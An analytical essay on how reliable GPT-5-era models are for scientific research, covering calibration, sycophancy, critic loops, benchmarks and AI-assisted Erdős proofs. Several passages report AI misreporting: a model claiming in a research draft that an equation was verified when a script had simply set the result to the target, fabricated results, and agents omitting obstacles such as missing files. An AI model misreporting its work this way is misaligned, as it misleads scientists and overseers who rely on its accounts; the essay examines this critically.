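The third row is the problem because of entanglement, in which two particles share a single state. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of a pair of particles whose spins always turn out opposite. In a Weinberg-type theory, Bob's Hamiltonian can include a term proportional to the average spin of his particle. This average is zero at first, so the term has no effect. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin up, Bob's must be down, so its average becomes −1 and the term takes effect. Her measurement instantly changes the rule that governs his particle, however far away he is. GPT-5's test compares the Hamiltonian at two points and doesn't include a measurement on an entangled pair.

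Hsu acknowledges that Weinberg's theory passes the test if operations at distant points can be done in either order, but argues that a nonlinear theory would not preserve this property over time, so Weinberg's theory fails. Lajos Diósi, a physicist at the Wigner Research Centre in Budapest, rejected that argument in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026). He proved that a local nonlinear theory does preserve the property and passes the test, and concluded that the central claim of Hsu's paper is incorrect.

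In a comment on Oppenheim's blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu defended the test by citing a newer nonlinear theory that David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed to avoid faster-than-light influences. Their theory fails the test, so Hsu suggested that the test might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He also thought the question worth re-examining because physicists were still proposing nonlinear theories. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, the physicist Kajuri partly agreed. He thought the idea neat and potentially useful for exposing nonlocality that is hard to see, as in Kaplan and Rajendran's theory. His view supports a narrower claim than the one in Hsu's paper, and doesn't show that the test works for Weinberg's theory.

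Kajuri also noticed that GPT-5 had left out an older result, by Torre and Varadarajan, that may undermine the whole approach. Hsu replied that the result concerned evolution over large stretches of spacetime, while his test used only very small steps.

This approach was a reasonable one for a sparring partner to suggest, but other models, Hsu and the journal's referees all failed to catch the error. Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the published paper, and none of them identified the error until he prompted them explicitly. Two independent checks that each miss 5% of errors would together miss only 0.25%, but if both miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Models that learned from much of the same text may well miss the same errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than Hsu's method needs.

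Other physicists did much of the work of correcting Hsu's paper. Oppenheim published his correction within weeks, probably sooner than he would have if Brockman had not publicised the paper. Diósi returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, which he wrote because he disagreed with Hsu. A year after Hsu's paper appeared, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) still noted that the argument had been rebutted.

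## Can a model be made to show the right amount of doubt?

In the January interview, Weil described two ways to make GPT-5's mistakes less harmful. OpenAI was trying to give the model "epistemological humility", so that it would introduce an idea with "Here's something to consider" rather than "Here's the answer". He also suggested feeding the model's answers back to it for criticism, because it often finds its own mistakes that way. The Decoder wrote that it remained to be seen whether the humility would go beyond rhetoric. Changing a model's wording is easy, but it helps a scientist only if the model expresses more doubt about its wrong ideas than about its right ones, and much of the usual training works against that.

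### Hedging and calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and compare the confidence in each group with the share of answers that are right. The average of these gaps, with larger groups given more weight, is called the expected calibration error.

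Suppose three models each propose the same 100 ideas, and 10 of the ideas are right, as in the previous section's examples.

| Model | Stated confidence | Ideas that are right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for every idea | 10 of 100 | 40 points |
| B | 10% for every idea | 10 of 100 | 0 |
| C | 40% for 20 ideas, 2.5% for the other 80 | 8 of the 20, 2 of the 80 | 0 |

Model A hedges everything and is still badly overconfident, because its ideas are right only a fifth as often as its stated confidence implies. If 90 of the ideas were right, the same hedge would be far too cautious, and a scientist who trusted it might ignore good suggestions.

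Model B is perfectly calibrated but, unlike model C, doesn't help a laboratory choose which idea to test. A laboratory that tested only the ideas that model C rated 40% likely to work would need two and a half experiments per success on average, compared with ten for model B. The laboratory in the earlier example, whose own ideas work one time in five, needs five. Model B would therefore slow it down and model C would speed it up, although both models propose the same 90 wrong ideas. The gain is greatest where checking is slow or expensive, so calibrated estimates like model C's would help a biologist more than a mathematician who can dismiss a bad idea in ten minutes.

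A model that puts "Here's something to consider" in front of every suggestion is at best like model B. The phrase is informative only if the model words some ideas more strongly than others, and the more strongly worded ideas are right more often.

### Why training rewards guessing

The best-known explanation of overconfidence comes from OpenAI. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to produce good calibration. If the model gave a group of statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training removes the excess.

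A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern and may appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. It may spread its probabilities sensibly over 365 dates, but it has to give one date to complete the sentence, so the reader sees a definite date.

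Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but it often makes calibration worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of being right, it earns p points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing gives a higher average score however small p is.

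Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. One was GPQA, Weil's example of how far models had come. Its questions have four options, so a model that knew 89% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would score about 92% on average, the same as GPT-5.2. The score doesn't show whether the model knew which of its answers were guesses. Training on software tests can create the same incentive to guess, since an agent that admits it could not fix a bug may get no more reward than one that submits broken code.

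The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, so a model with confidence p would score p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average by answering. This equals (p − t)/(1 − t), so the model should answer only if p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is three points (the paper prints two, but its formula gives three). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and even the model that is 80% sure should abstain.

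Because the question states the threshold, one model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. Researchers can check this by asking the same questions at several thresholds. As the threshold t rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and more than a fraction t of its answers should be right. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. It doesn't require the model to state probabilities, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

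OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher if only right answers count, but deducting even a twentieth of a point per error would put the newer one ahead. With a full point deducted, o4-mini would score −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, while a program that always answered "I don't know" would score zero and beat both. The models had not been given that scoring rule, so this isn't a fair test of them. Still, even the more cautious model was wrong more often than right when it answered.

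I find the scoring argument convincing about what the tests reward, but less convincing about how much overconfidence they cause, because Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see what changed. The argument also assumes that every answer is right, wrong or an abstention, but a research idea can be partly right, or right but already published. Open questions have no answer key, so developers would have to train the model on questions with known answers and hope that it would also be cautious on open ones.

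OpenAI argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. In its example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of the language has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. GPT-5 is like the second model when it works on research, because it has extensive knowledge of the field but can't look up whether a new idea is right. Calibration may therefore be harder in research than the example suggests.

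### How sycophancy adds to the problem

Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model can get higher ratings by sounding sure. People also tend to like being agreed with, so this training can encourage sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters its user at the expense of accuracy.

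Sycophancy makes a model's confidence depend on what the user already believes. Suppose a scientist gives her hypothesis a 30% chance of being right, and asks a model that endorses 95% of right hypotheses and 80% of wrong ones. If the model endorses hers, the chance rises only to 34%. If the model endorsed just 20% of wrong hypotheses, its endorsement would raise the chance to 67%. The two replies might be identical, so she can't tell how much an endorsement should raise her confidence unless she knows how often the model endorses wrong hypotheses.

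Timothy Gowers's experience, which Bubeck and colleagues include in their collection, suggests that the precision of the question matters. GPT-5 tended to endorse his vaguer ideas. But when he proposed specific ways to build graphs that would look random to any fast algorithm, GPT-5 Pro found a flaw in each within seconds. One construction, for example, produced a matrix whose rank was far lower than a random graph's, which a computer can check easily. GPT-5 Pro always told him first that it liked the idea, but this did no harm because the proposals were specific enough to refute.

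### Using the model as its own critic

Weil's critic could use two copies of the model. The first copy answers the scientist's question, and the second receives the question and answer with instructions to look for mistakes. The first copy then revises or abandons its answer in response to the second copy's objections. This repeats until the second copy has no more objections or the system reaches a limit on time or cost. The scientist sees the result only after the exchange ends.

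Even a mediocre critic can help a great deal. Suppose that 10 of 100 ideas are right, and that the critic rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Nine right ideas and 18 wrong ones get through, so the share of right ideas rises from a tenth to a third. The scientist checks 27 ideas instead of 100 and loses one right idea.

Repeating the process helps less than it might seem to, because the author and critic are copies of the same model and may miss the same errors. If the author revises until the critic finds no more errors, any that remain are ones the critic can't detect. The final answer may then be more convincing than the first draft but still wrong. Stephen Hsu's physics paper went through a similar loop, with different models checking one another, and still contained an error that Jonathan Oppenheim found.

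A mistake that Gowers describes shows that a critic may need a person to notice which step is doubtful. He asked GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions was compact, which roughly means that any sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a limit in the set. Each function in the set, and its Fourier transform, had to stay below a fixed bell curve. GPT-5 answered no, and offered a standard family called the Hermite functions as a counterexample. Each of these does eventually fall below such a curve, and Gowers accepted the argument. While writing about the episode, he began to doubt whether any single curve could lie above all of them. He asked GPT-5 Pro, which quickly proved that none could, so the counterexample failed. It then gave an argument that the set was compact after all. When Gowers asked for details, it first cited a paper that he couldn't find, and then a real one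 that seemed to confirm the result.

A critic has even less to examine when a model's answer is negative. Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After about five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new conversation, he gave it the simpler version of the problem for empty space, which it solved. He then asked about the black hole again, and it found the right symmetries in 18 minutes. Lupsasca knew the first answer was wrong because he had recently worked out the symmetries himself. A physicist who hadn't would have had a confident answer but no formula to test.

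A critic that looks only for mathematical errors would also miss that a proof has already been published. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes and did the critic's job themselves, challenging its faulty arguments until it produced a correct proof. But Noga Alon had already published the same proof. A loop meant for research would therefore need to search for earlier work as well as for errors.

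Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model in a similar loop, but evaluates the model's output more reliably. The model proposes changes to a computer program, and separate code runs and scores each new version. The system then starts the next round from the most promising versions. If the task is to pack circles into a square, for instance, the scoring code can check that none overlap and measure how much space they fill. Fluent explanations don't raise the score, and most of the model's proposals can be bad as long as a few improve it.

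As Bubeck and colleagues point out, AlphaEvolve suits search problems with a well-defined objective, while GPT-5 can take any kind of question. Because GPT-5 is so general, there is often no way to compute a score for its answers. No program could have checked for Hsu whether GPT-5's test captured what relativity requires. Lean can provide an outside check on a proof once someone has translated the argument. In a laboratory, the check is an experiment, and each round of the loop takes as long as the experiment does. AlphaEvolve's approach can also go wrong if the score leaves out something that matters, since the system will then improve the score rather than what the scientist wanted.

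### Error rates from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report on safety and reliability tests, with each major model. According to AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, the card for GPT-5.2 Thinking reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. An AI grader with web access checked the answers to thousands of prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. It found at least one major error in 5.8% of responses, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and at least half of GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 reversed that decline. The error rates may be higher in research, where the grader would have trouble finding the right answer online.

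OpenAI tested later models on conversations in which users had reported factual errors. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial further drop in errors, especially when the model is set to reason only briefly. Because OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, the results can't be compared with the percentages for GPT-5.2. They also don't measure calibration, because they show how often the models made errors but not how confident they sounded when they were wrong.

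The GPT-5.6 card measures something closer to Weil's humility, in a category called concealed uncertainty. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final reply to past ChatGPT conversations, then used an automated judge to look for misbehaviour. Concealed uncertainty was 10% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, and false accounts of completed work were about 30% less common. I would not put much weight on the 10%, because OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, and its simulated rates typically differed from real ones by a factor of about 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error, but perhaps not enough to make such a small change reliable.

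An incident inside OpenAI is more worrying for scientists. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the model's reasoning showed that this was false. When someone challenged the model, it found that the script had simply set the result equal to the known target. A critic could have caught the problem by reading the script, but not from the draft alone. OpenAI calls such behaviour rare, but reports other cases in which the model fabricated research results.

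GPT-6 Astra did much better on tests of this kind. On coding tasks that OpenAI chose to get models to misreport their work, it made false statements a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. When the search tool was broken, it failed to report this a tenth as often as Sol. Both comparisons used the highest reasoning setting and left out the instructions OpenAI normally adds to discourage this behaviour.

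The improvement did not continue on every measure. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. An unreported obstacle can matter more to a scientist than a badly worded claim, because nothing in the text would warn her. If an agent leaves out one of five datasets without saying so, she may trust a conclusion that rests on less evidence than she thinks. The research group Epoch AI also found that models overstated their results when it asked them to do AI research.

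### An independent test of when to abstain

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests whether they decline questions they can't answer. Its test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers science, health, law, software and other subjects. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining, as Kalai and colleagues propose for t = 0.5. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

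In autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 70%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable answered more questions correctly, but Carbon was much better at declining those it couldn't answer correctly. If each wrong answer lost three points, as it would at t = 0.75, Fable's score would fall to about 2 and Carbon's only to about 45.

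In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1. The October update removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable, but no OpenAI model was in the top three on the new one. The models' scores on published and unpublished questions were almost identical, which suggests they had not simply memorised the published ones.

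A low hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. The lowest in September was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost never gave a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. A model can achieve this by declining nearly everything, which makes it safe but not very useful. The net score corrects for this, but it tests only one threshold, and only on questions with known answers. A good net score is encouraging for a scientist who wants to look up a melting point, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can tell a promising hypothesis from a poor one.

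OpenAI does not appear to have published a method or test called "epistemological humility". Its work on hallucinations, which describes abstaining as part of humility, came out four months before Weil's interview, and its later tests of concealed uncertainty and misreported work cover parts of what he described. The humility he wanted for scientists seems to have remained an aim. To show that a model had it, OpenAI would need to record how confidently the model presented many research ideas, then wait to see which ones held up. Mathematicians could check many of the ideas within days, but laboratories would need months.

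## What could GPT-5.2 do in research when Weil spoke?

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 could correctly answer more than 90% of graduate-level science questions, and with help from other software it had proved a few conjectures for which nobody could find a published proof. Weil went further, telling *MIT Technology Review* that the models were no longer just better than 90% of graduate students but "really at the frontier of human abilities", as The Decoder reported. He also said that GPT-5.2 had read nearly every paper of the past 30 years, so it could offer analogies from fields where a scientist would struggle to find a collaborator. The evidence supports his claim about the model's breadth much better than his claim that it was at the frontier.

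### The benchmark scores

Specialists wrote GPQA's multiple-choice questions so that a clever person from another field would fail them even with a search engine. FrontierMath, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of original problems by mathematicians. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. OpenAI gave these scores in its January report on AI in science:

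| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4% | 93.2% |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 40.3% | Not given |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 (hardest) | Not given | 31% |

OpenAI put human experts at 65%, a little below The Decoder's figure. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is slightly uneven, because the model's score comes from Diamond, a selection of 198 questions, while the 65% comes from the larger original set. This doesn't matter much, because the gap between GPT-5.2 and the experts is so wide. The scores of GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro differ by fewer than two questions.

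GPT-5.2 therefore beat the typical specialist in three sciences at once, which hardly any person could do. But the best human performance on GPQA is higher still, close to 100% by construction, because whoever wrote each question knew the answer. The test also leaves out most of what a researcher does. Scientists have to find questions worth asking, and they don't get four possible answers with a guarantee that one is right.

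Models that score well on average can also have odd weaknesses. OpenAI cites ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions. The leading models of the time beat human chemists on it on average, but they struggled with some basic tasks and made overconfident errors.

FrontierMath is closer to research. According to OpenAI, even a smart PhD student in mathematics could not solve the problems in a few hours, so GPT-5.2 Thinking's score of 40.3% is good evidence for Weil's remark about graduate students. It is weaker evidence about the frontier, since the model failed on about three in five problems that mathematicians had written and solved. OpenAI likens the harder Tier 4 problems to "mini research projects", and GPT-5.2 Pro still solved 31% of them. The drop from 40.3% probably understates how much harder Tier 4 is, because Pro uses more computation than Thinking.

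A correct answer on FrontierMath doesn't show that the model could have proved it. A model can compute a few small cases, guess the pattern and get full marks without showing that the pattern continues, as a mathematician would have to. Newer models have beaten both of GPT-5.2's FrontierMath scores, and the best models score so close to the maximum on GPQA that it no longer separates them.

### Two results that people already had

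OpenAI's other evidence came from scientists' accounts of working with its models. Bubeck and colleagues collected a dozen of these accounts in November 2025, a month before GPT-5.2 came out, so the accounts describe its predecessor, GPT-5. In some, the scientist asked for a result that he already knew but the model could not have seen. He could then easily check the answer and see how far the model got on a real research question.

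Sébastien Bubeck's own example concerns gradient descent, the standard way to find the lowest point of a function f. At each step, the method moves downhill by the slope times a fixed number η, the step size. If f is convex (shaped like a bowl) and its slope changes at a rate of at most L, the method works whenever η is below 2/L. In 2025 Guy Barzilai, Ohad Shamir and Moslem Zamani asked a new question about the method: for which step sizes does each step lower f by no more than the step before?

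Larger steps can break this pattern. One example is a function that equals x²/2 up to x = 0.5 and then continues as a straight line, so that L = 1. Starting from x = −1 with a step size of 1.8, the method moves to 0.8 and then to −0.1. The function falls from 0.5 to 0.275 and then to 0.005, so the second drop (0.27) is larger than the first (0.225). With a step size of 1.5, the second drop (about 0.09) is smaller than the first (0.375).

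The first version of the three mathematicians' paper proved that the drops never grow if the step size η is at most 1/L, and that they can grow if η is above 1.75/L. The second version proved that they never grow for any η up to 1.75/L. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the condition. After 17 and a half minutes, it produced a proof for step sizes up to 1.5/L, two-thirds of the way from the original 1/L to the best possible bound.

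Bubeck checked that the proof was correct and that the model had not searched the web. The proof combines standard inequalities for convex functions to show that D₁ − D₂ ≥ (3/(2L) − η)|Δ|², where D₁ and D₂ are two successive drops and Δ is the change in slope between the two steps. The right-hand side can't be negative if η is at most 3/(2L), or 1.5/L. The human proof reaches 1.75/L by cleverly weighting several inequalities so that certain terms cancel, a step GPT-5 Pro did not find.

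Bubeck estimated that some experts could have got from 1/L to 1.5/L in hours and that most would have needed a few days. GPT-5 Pro therefore seems to have done a few days' expert work in under 20 minutes, though its result fell short of what the experts themselves achieved. Bubeck added that OpenAI's internal models, which could think for hours, had derived 1.75/L without seeing the paper, but scientists outside the company could not use those models.

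Alex Lupsasca's test on black holes shows how much a model's answer can depend on the person asking. GPT-5 Pro found the symmetries of his black-hole equation only after a wrong first answer and a warm-up on the same problem for empty space. A symmetry is a transformation that turns any solution of the equation into another solution. Lupsasca had found three that together help explain why a steady tidal pull does not deform black holes.

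The warm-up was a bigger hint than it looks. Let M be the black hole's mass, a its spin, r the distance from the centre and x the cosine of the angle from the axis, and write Δ for r² − 2Mr + a². The substitution ρ = √(Δ(1 − x²)), z = (r − M)x then turns the black-hole equation into the one for empty space. Someone who has the symmetries of the empty-space equation can get those of the black-hole equation by changing coordinates, and Lupsasca suspected that GPT-5 Pro might have done something like this. The model still had to carry out a long calculation correctly, but Lupsasca had chosen the easier problem for it to start with.

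OpenAI's January report says Lupsasca gave GPT-5 Pro the equation "with minimal guidance" and it returned the symmetries after about 18 minutes. OpenAI left out the failed attempt and the warm-up, so anyone who read only the report would overestimate what the model could do unaided.

### New results with an expert in charge

In other accounts, the scientists did not have the answer. Robert Scherrer had spent about six months on an integral that gives the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe. He had solved it only for even-numbered frequencies in the simplest case. GPT-5 Pro worked on the odd ones for several hours without giving an answer, and Scherrer stopped it. He then asked again, this time mentioning his earlier paper, and after 40 minutes the model gave him a formula, derived by a different method from his, and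 a correction term he hadn't known about. He could trust it fairly quickly because his computer simulations had already suggested what the answer should look like.

Brian Spears, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, used GPT-5 to model how a fusion reaction spreads from hot fuel into cold fuel. In minutes, the model chose suitable equations and wrote the code, which he thought would have taken him a few days. It was much worse at finding conditions that made the simulation interesting. It returned empty, noisy or invalid results "while claiming that glory had been achieved", and Spears spent several hours adjusting the settings himself. When he pointed to a specific fault, it often found a sophisticated fix. He warned that working this way takes a very confident physicist who can recognize wrong assertions and real solutions.

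Ernest Ryu's result is the most impressive of the human-guided cases in OpenAI's January report. Ryu, a mathematician who studies optimisation, chose a question about Nesterov acceleration, a refinement of gradient descent that carries some momentum from one step to the next. Mathematicians knew that the method quickly brings a function's value down to its minimum. But a function can have many lowest points, like a valley with a flat floor, and they didn't know whether the method always settles on one of them or might drift along the floor for ever. Ryu picked the problem because others had tried it, yet it seemed simple enough to have a short proof.

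Ryu worked with ChatGPT from eight until midnight on three consecutive evenings. Its first proof contained a calculation error. Ryu corrected this, added the steps that worked to a growing prompt, dropped approaches that led nowhere and steered the model towards others. On the third evening, ChatGPT took a small step that looked different from the rest and led to the proof. Ryu checked the argument more than three times, then had a student verify it. This proof treated the method as a continuous motion, and ChatGPT needed only one more prompt to adapt it to the step-by-step algorithm.

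The new part of the argument fits on a page, and it settled a question specialists had cared about. Ryu estimated that ChatGPT made him three to ten times as fast at exploring possible approaches. Programmers' own estimates of this kind proved very unreliable in METR's trial, and Ryu had no comparison without AI. Still, about 12 hours is very little time to solve an open problem that others had attempted.

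Timothy Gowers set a higher standard in his contribution to the November paper. He thinks he deserves to be a joint author with one of his PhD students if he struggles with the problem and finds an idea that takes more than standard expertise, but not if he just supplies a helpful idea in conversation because he happens to have the relevant expertise. In his experience, GPT-5 could contribute ideas as a knowledgeable supervisor would, but had not reached the level of a joint author.

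GPT-5 took 22 seconds to answer an earlier version of Gowers's compactness question, with a proof based on a lemma he had never heard of. He thought this had saved him one to three hours. He did not expect a model to have the main idea for a difficult problem, by which he meant one that experts in the area can't solve with their usual techniques. By that standard, GPT-5 was not at the frontier of human abilities in November, although it could bring a mathematician up to date on unfamiliar parts of the subject faster than most colleagues could.

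### The Erdős proofs of January 2026

Better evidence came in January, when GPT-5.2 helped to resolve some Erdős problems that appeared to have no existing solution. In October, GPT-5 had only found solutions that already existed. According to OpenAI's report, GPT-5.2 helped to prove problems 281, 728 and 729 and to disprove 397. Problem 728 is the best documented of the four.

The problem is about factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Suppose that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Erdős and three co-authors asked how large the excess a + b − n can be. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the excess is 2, and 10! × 2! is 12 times 7! × 5!. Their statement of the question was vague, because very large values of a and b give an enormous excess for trivial reasons.

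According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026), Kevin Barreto, a participant in the forum on Thomas Bloom's website, obtained an argument in ordinary mathematical language from GPT-5.2 Pro. He passed it to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean. Besides translating mathematics into Lean, Aristotle can find errors in it. Harmonic's paper *Aristotle* (2025) reports that the system found four exercises in a textbook by Terence Tao that were false as written, and gave a counterexample to each. It also repaired some minor errors in GPT-5.2's argument, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

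Barreto announced the result on 4 January. Lean had verified the proof, but the forum decided it answered only one reading of a vague question and counted it as partial progress. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the forum now thought Erdős had meant. Its answer was yes, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version. Some participants thought a person had supplied a mathematical observation, but Barreto explained that nobody had. People did make an important contribution, though, by working out what the question was.

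The final result is that, for infinitely many n, the excess can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, with a and b both well below n. The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so k is the excess. It then has to show that each prime p divides the binomial coefficient C(2m, m) at least as many times as it divides C(m + k, k).

By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For m = 5, the binary sum 101 + 101 has two carries, and C(10, 5) = 252 can be halved exactly twice. The proof therefore needs an m that produces many carries in every relevant base, while none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. It counts the values of m between M and 2M that break at least one of these conditions. For large M, they don't account for every value in the range, so at least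 one value satisfies both.

A forum participant known for finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved searched for an earlier solution to problem 728 and found none. But the method was not new, since Carl Pomerance had used similar ideas in a 2015 paper on the same binomial coefficients. When someone from the forum asked him about the AI proof, he replied that he could get a similar result by modifying his own argument, using a lemma identical to one in the new proof. He wrote this up in a short note, and some of his bounds were slightly stronger.

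Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" and saw a genuine increase in what the tools could do. He also pointed out that nobody had published a solution before because the forum had reconstructed the intended question only in the previous few months. Although Problem 728 had been in print for decades, mathematicians had hardly had a chance to try the intended version.

Counting the other results overstates what they add. AI systems solved problem 729 on 10 January and problem 401 a day later, but it then turned out that modifying the argument for 728 would settle both. Two of the four problems on OpenAI's list therefore share one idea. OpenAI says that Tao validated the four solutions, but it does not say how many attempts the model needed for 281 and 397 or what people contributed to them.

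Later AI proofs impressed mathematicians more. According to Nature, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto found the AI proof of problem 1196 "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls OpenAI's counterexample of May 2026 the first historically significant AI proof. The January proofs were real but minor, and they were good evidence that GPT-5.2 could apply known techniques to a new question without a mathematician guiding each step. This fits Weil's picture of a model that has read almost everything.

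### How often the models failed

These successes don't show how many attempts failed. Tao (2026) raised this problem on 17 January, nine days before Weil's interview appeared. A person or company whose model makes no progress on an open problem has little reason to announce it, and few people share such news when they do. Tao praised a project in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven gave Erdős problems to leading models and recorded failures as well as successes. He wrote that the true success rate was "only on the level of a percentage point or two".

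With more than 600 problems open, that still comes to roughly six to twelve solutions, which Tao considered impressive. But nearly all were among the easier problems, and he saw no sign that the median Erdős problem was within reach. A mathematician who gave GPT-5.2 a random open Erdős problem should have expected to get nothing.

Tao also cautioned that solving an Erdős problem that has been open for 50 years may be less of an achievement than it sounds, because many of the easier ones have received little attention. He noted too that some AI solutions had turned out to be in the literature already. Scientific American used a list that Tao started to count about 100 problems that AI had helped to reclassify as solved since October. Most of that help was literature search, but the magazine knew of at least two original proofs that had needed little human input.

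Tao also noticed a trade-off between how much of the work AI did and how hard or novel the solution was. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly followed standard techniques. For harder and more original solutions, people used AI for a crucial calculation or a proof of one step. For the most difficult papers, mathematicians did nearly everything themselves and used AI for code, references or pictures. GPT-5.2 could therefore solve some problems alone and help people with work near the frontier, but there was little evidence that it could do frontier work on its own.

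In September 2024, Tao compared an earlier OpenAI model to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Nicholson (2026) reports in *Terence Tao*, an article on OpenAI's forum, that by March 2026 Tao thought current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics. A low success rate is compatible with that judgement, because a tool can be useful every day for searches and calculations without solving open problems.

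The same selection affects OpenAI's case studies. Half of the November paper's authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. Two of the three profiles in the January report are of Ryu and Lupsasca, who had both since joined the company, and the third is of Retro Biosciences, which was working with OpenAI on proteins. Weil stressed that most of the scientists in the case studies had approached OpenAI. This makes their enthusiasm more credible but also makes them less typical, since a biologist who got nothing useful out of GPT-5 had no reason to write to the company. If 1,000 scientists each tried a problem that the model had a 2% chance of solving, about 20 would succeed, which is more than enough to fill a report that leaves out the other 980.

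Bubeck and colleagues describe several failures in detail and warn that results can depend on small differences in wording. Bubeck also says that the gradient-descent paper was the first he tried, not one he picked after others had failed. But he chose it carefully as a suitable test, and a dozen such examples can't establish a success rate.

Google DeepMind did report a success rate when it ran its own system on a large number of Erdős problems. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), experts graded 200 of the candidate solutions and found 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". The other 187 also took experts' time. Checking arguments by hand is so much work that the combination with Lean mattered a great deal in January, because Barreto did not have to find a specialist to tell him whether the proof was sound.

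*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a later benchmark, was designed to count failures from the start. It gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required them to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Bloom chose the problems for their interest and difficulty, so they are harder than the ones solved in January. GPT-6 Astra, released eight months after Weil's interview, solved two of them (3%).

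## What became of OpenAI's science team?

On 17 April 2026, less than three months after his interview appeared, Weil announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and the company split his team among its other research groups. Prism, the team's application for writing papers, went to the group that develops the coding agent Codex. OpenAI continued to fund and court scientists, and in September it said it had met a separate goal of building an AI research intern.

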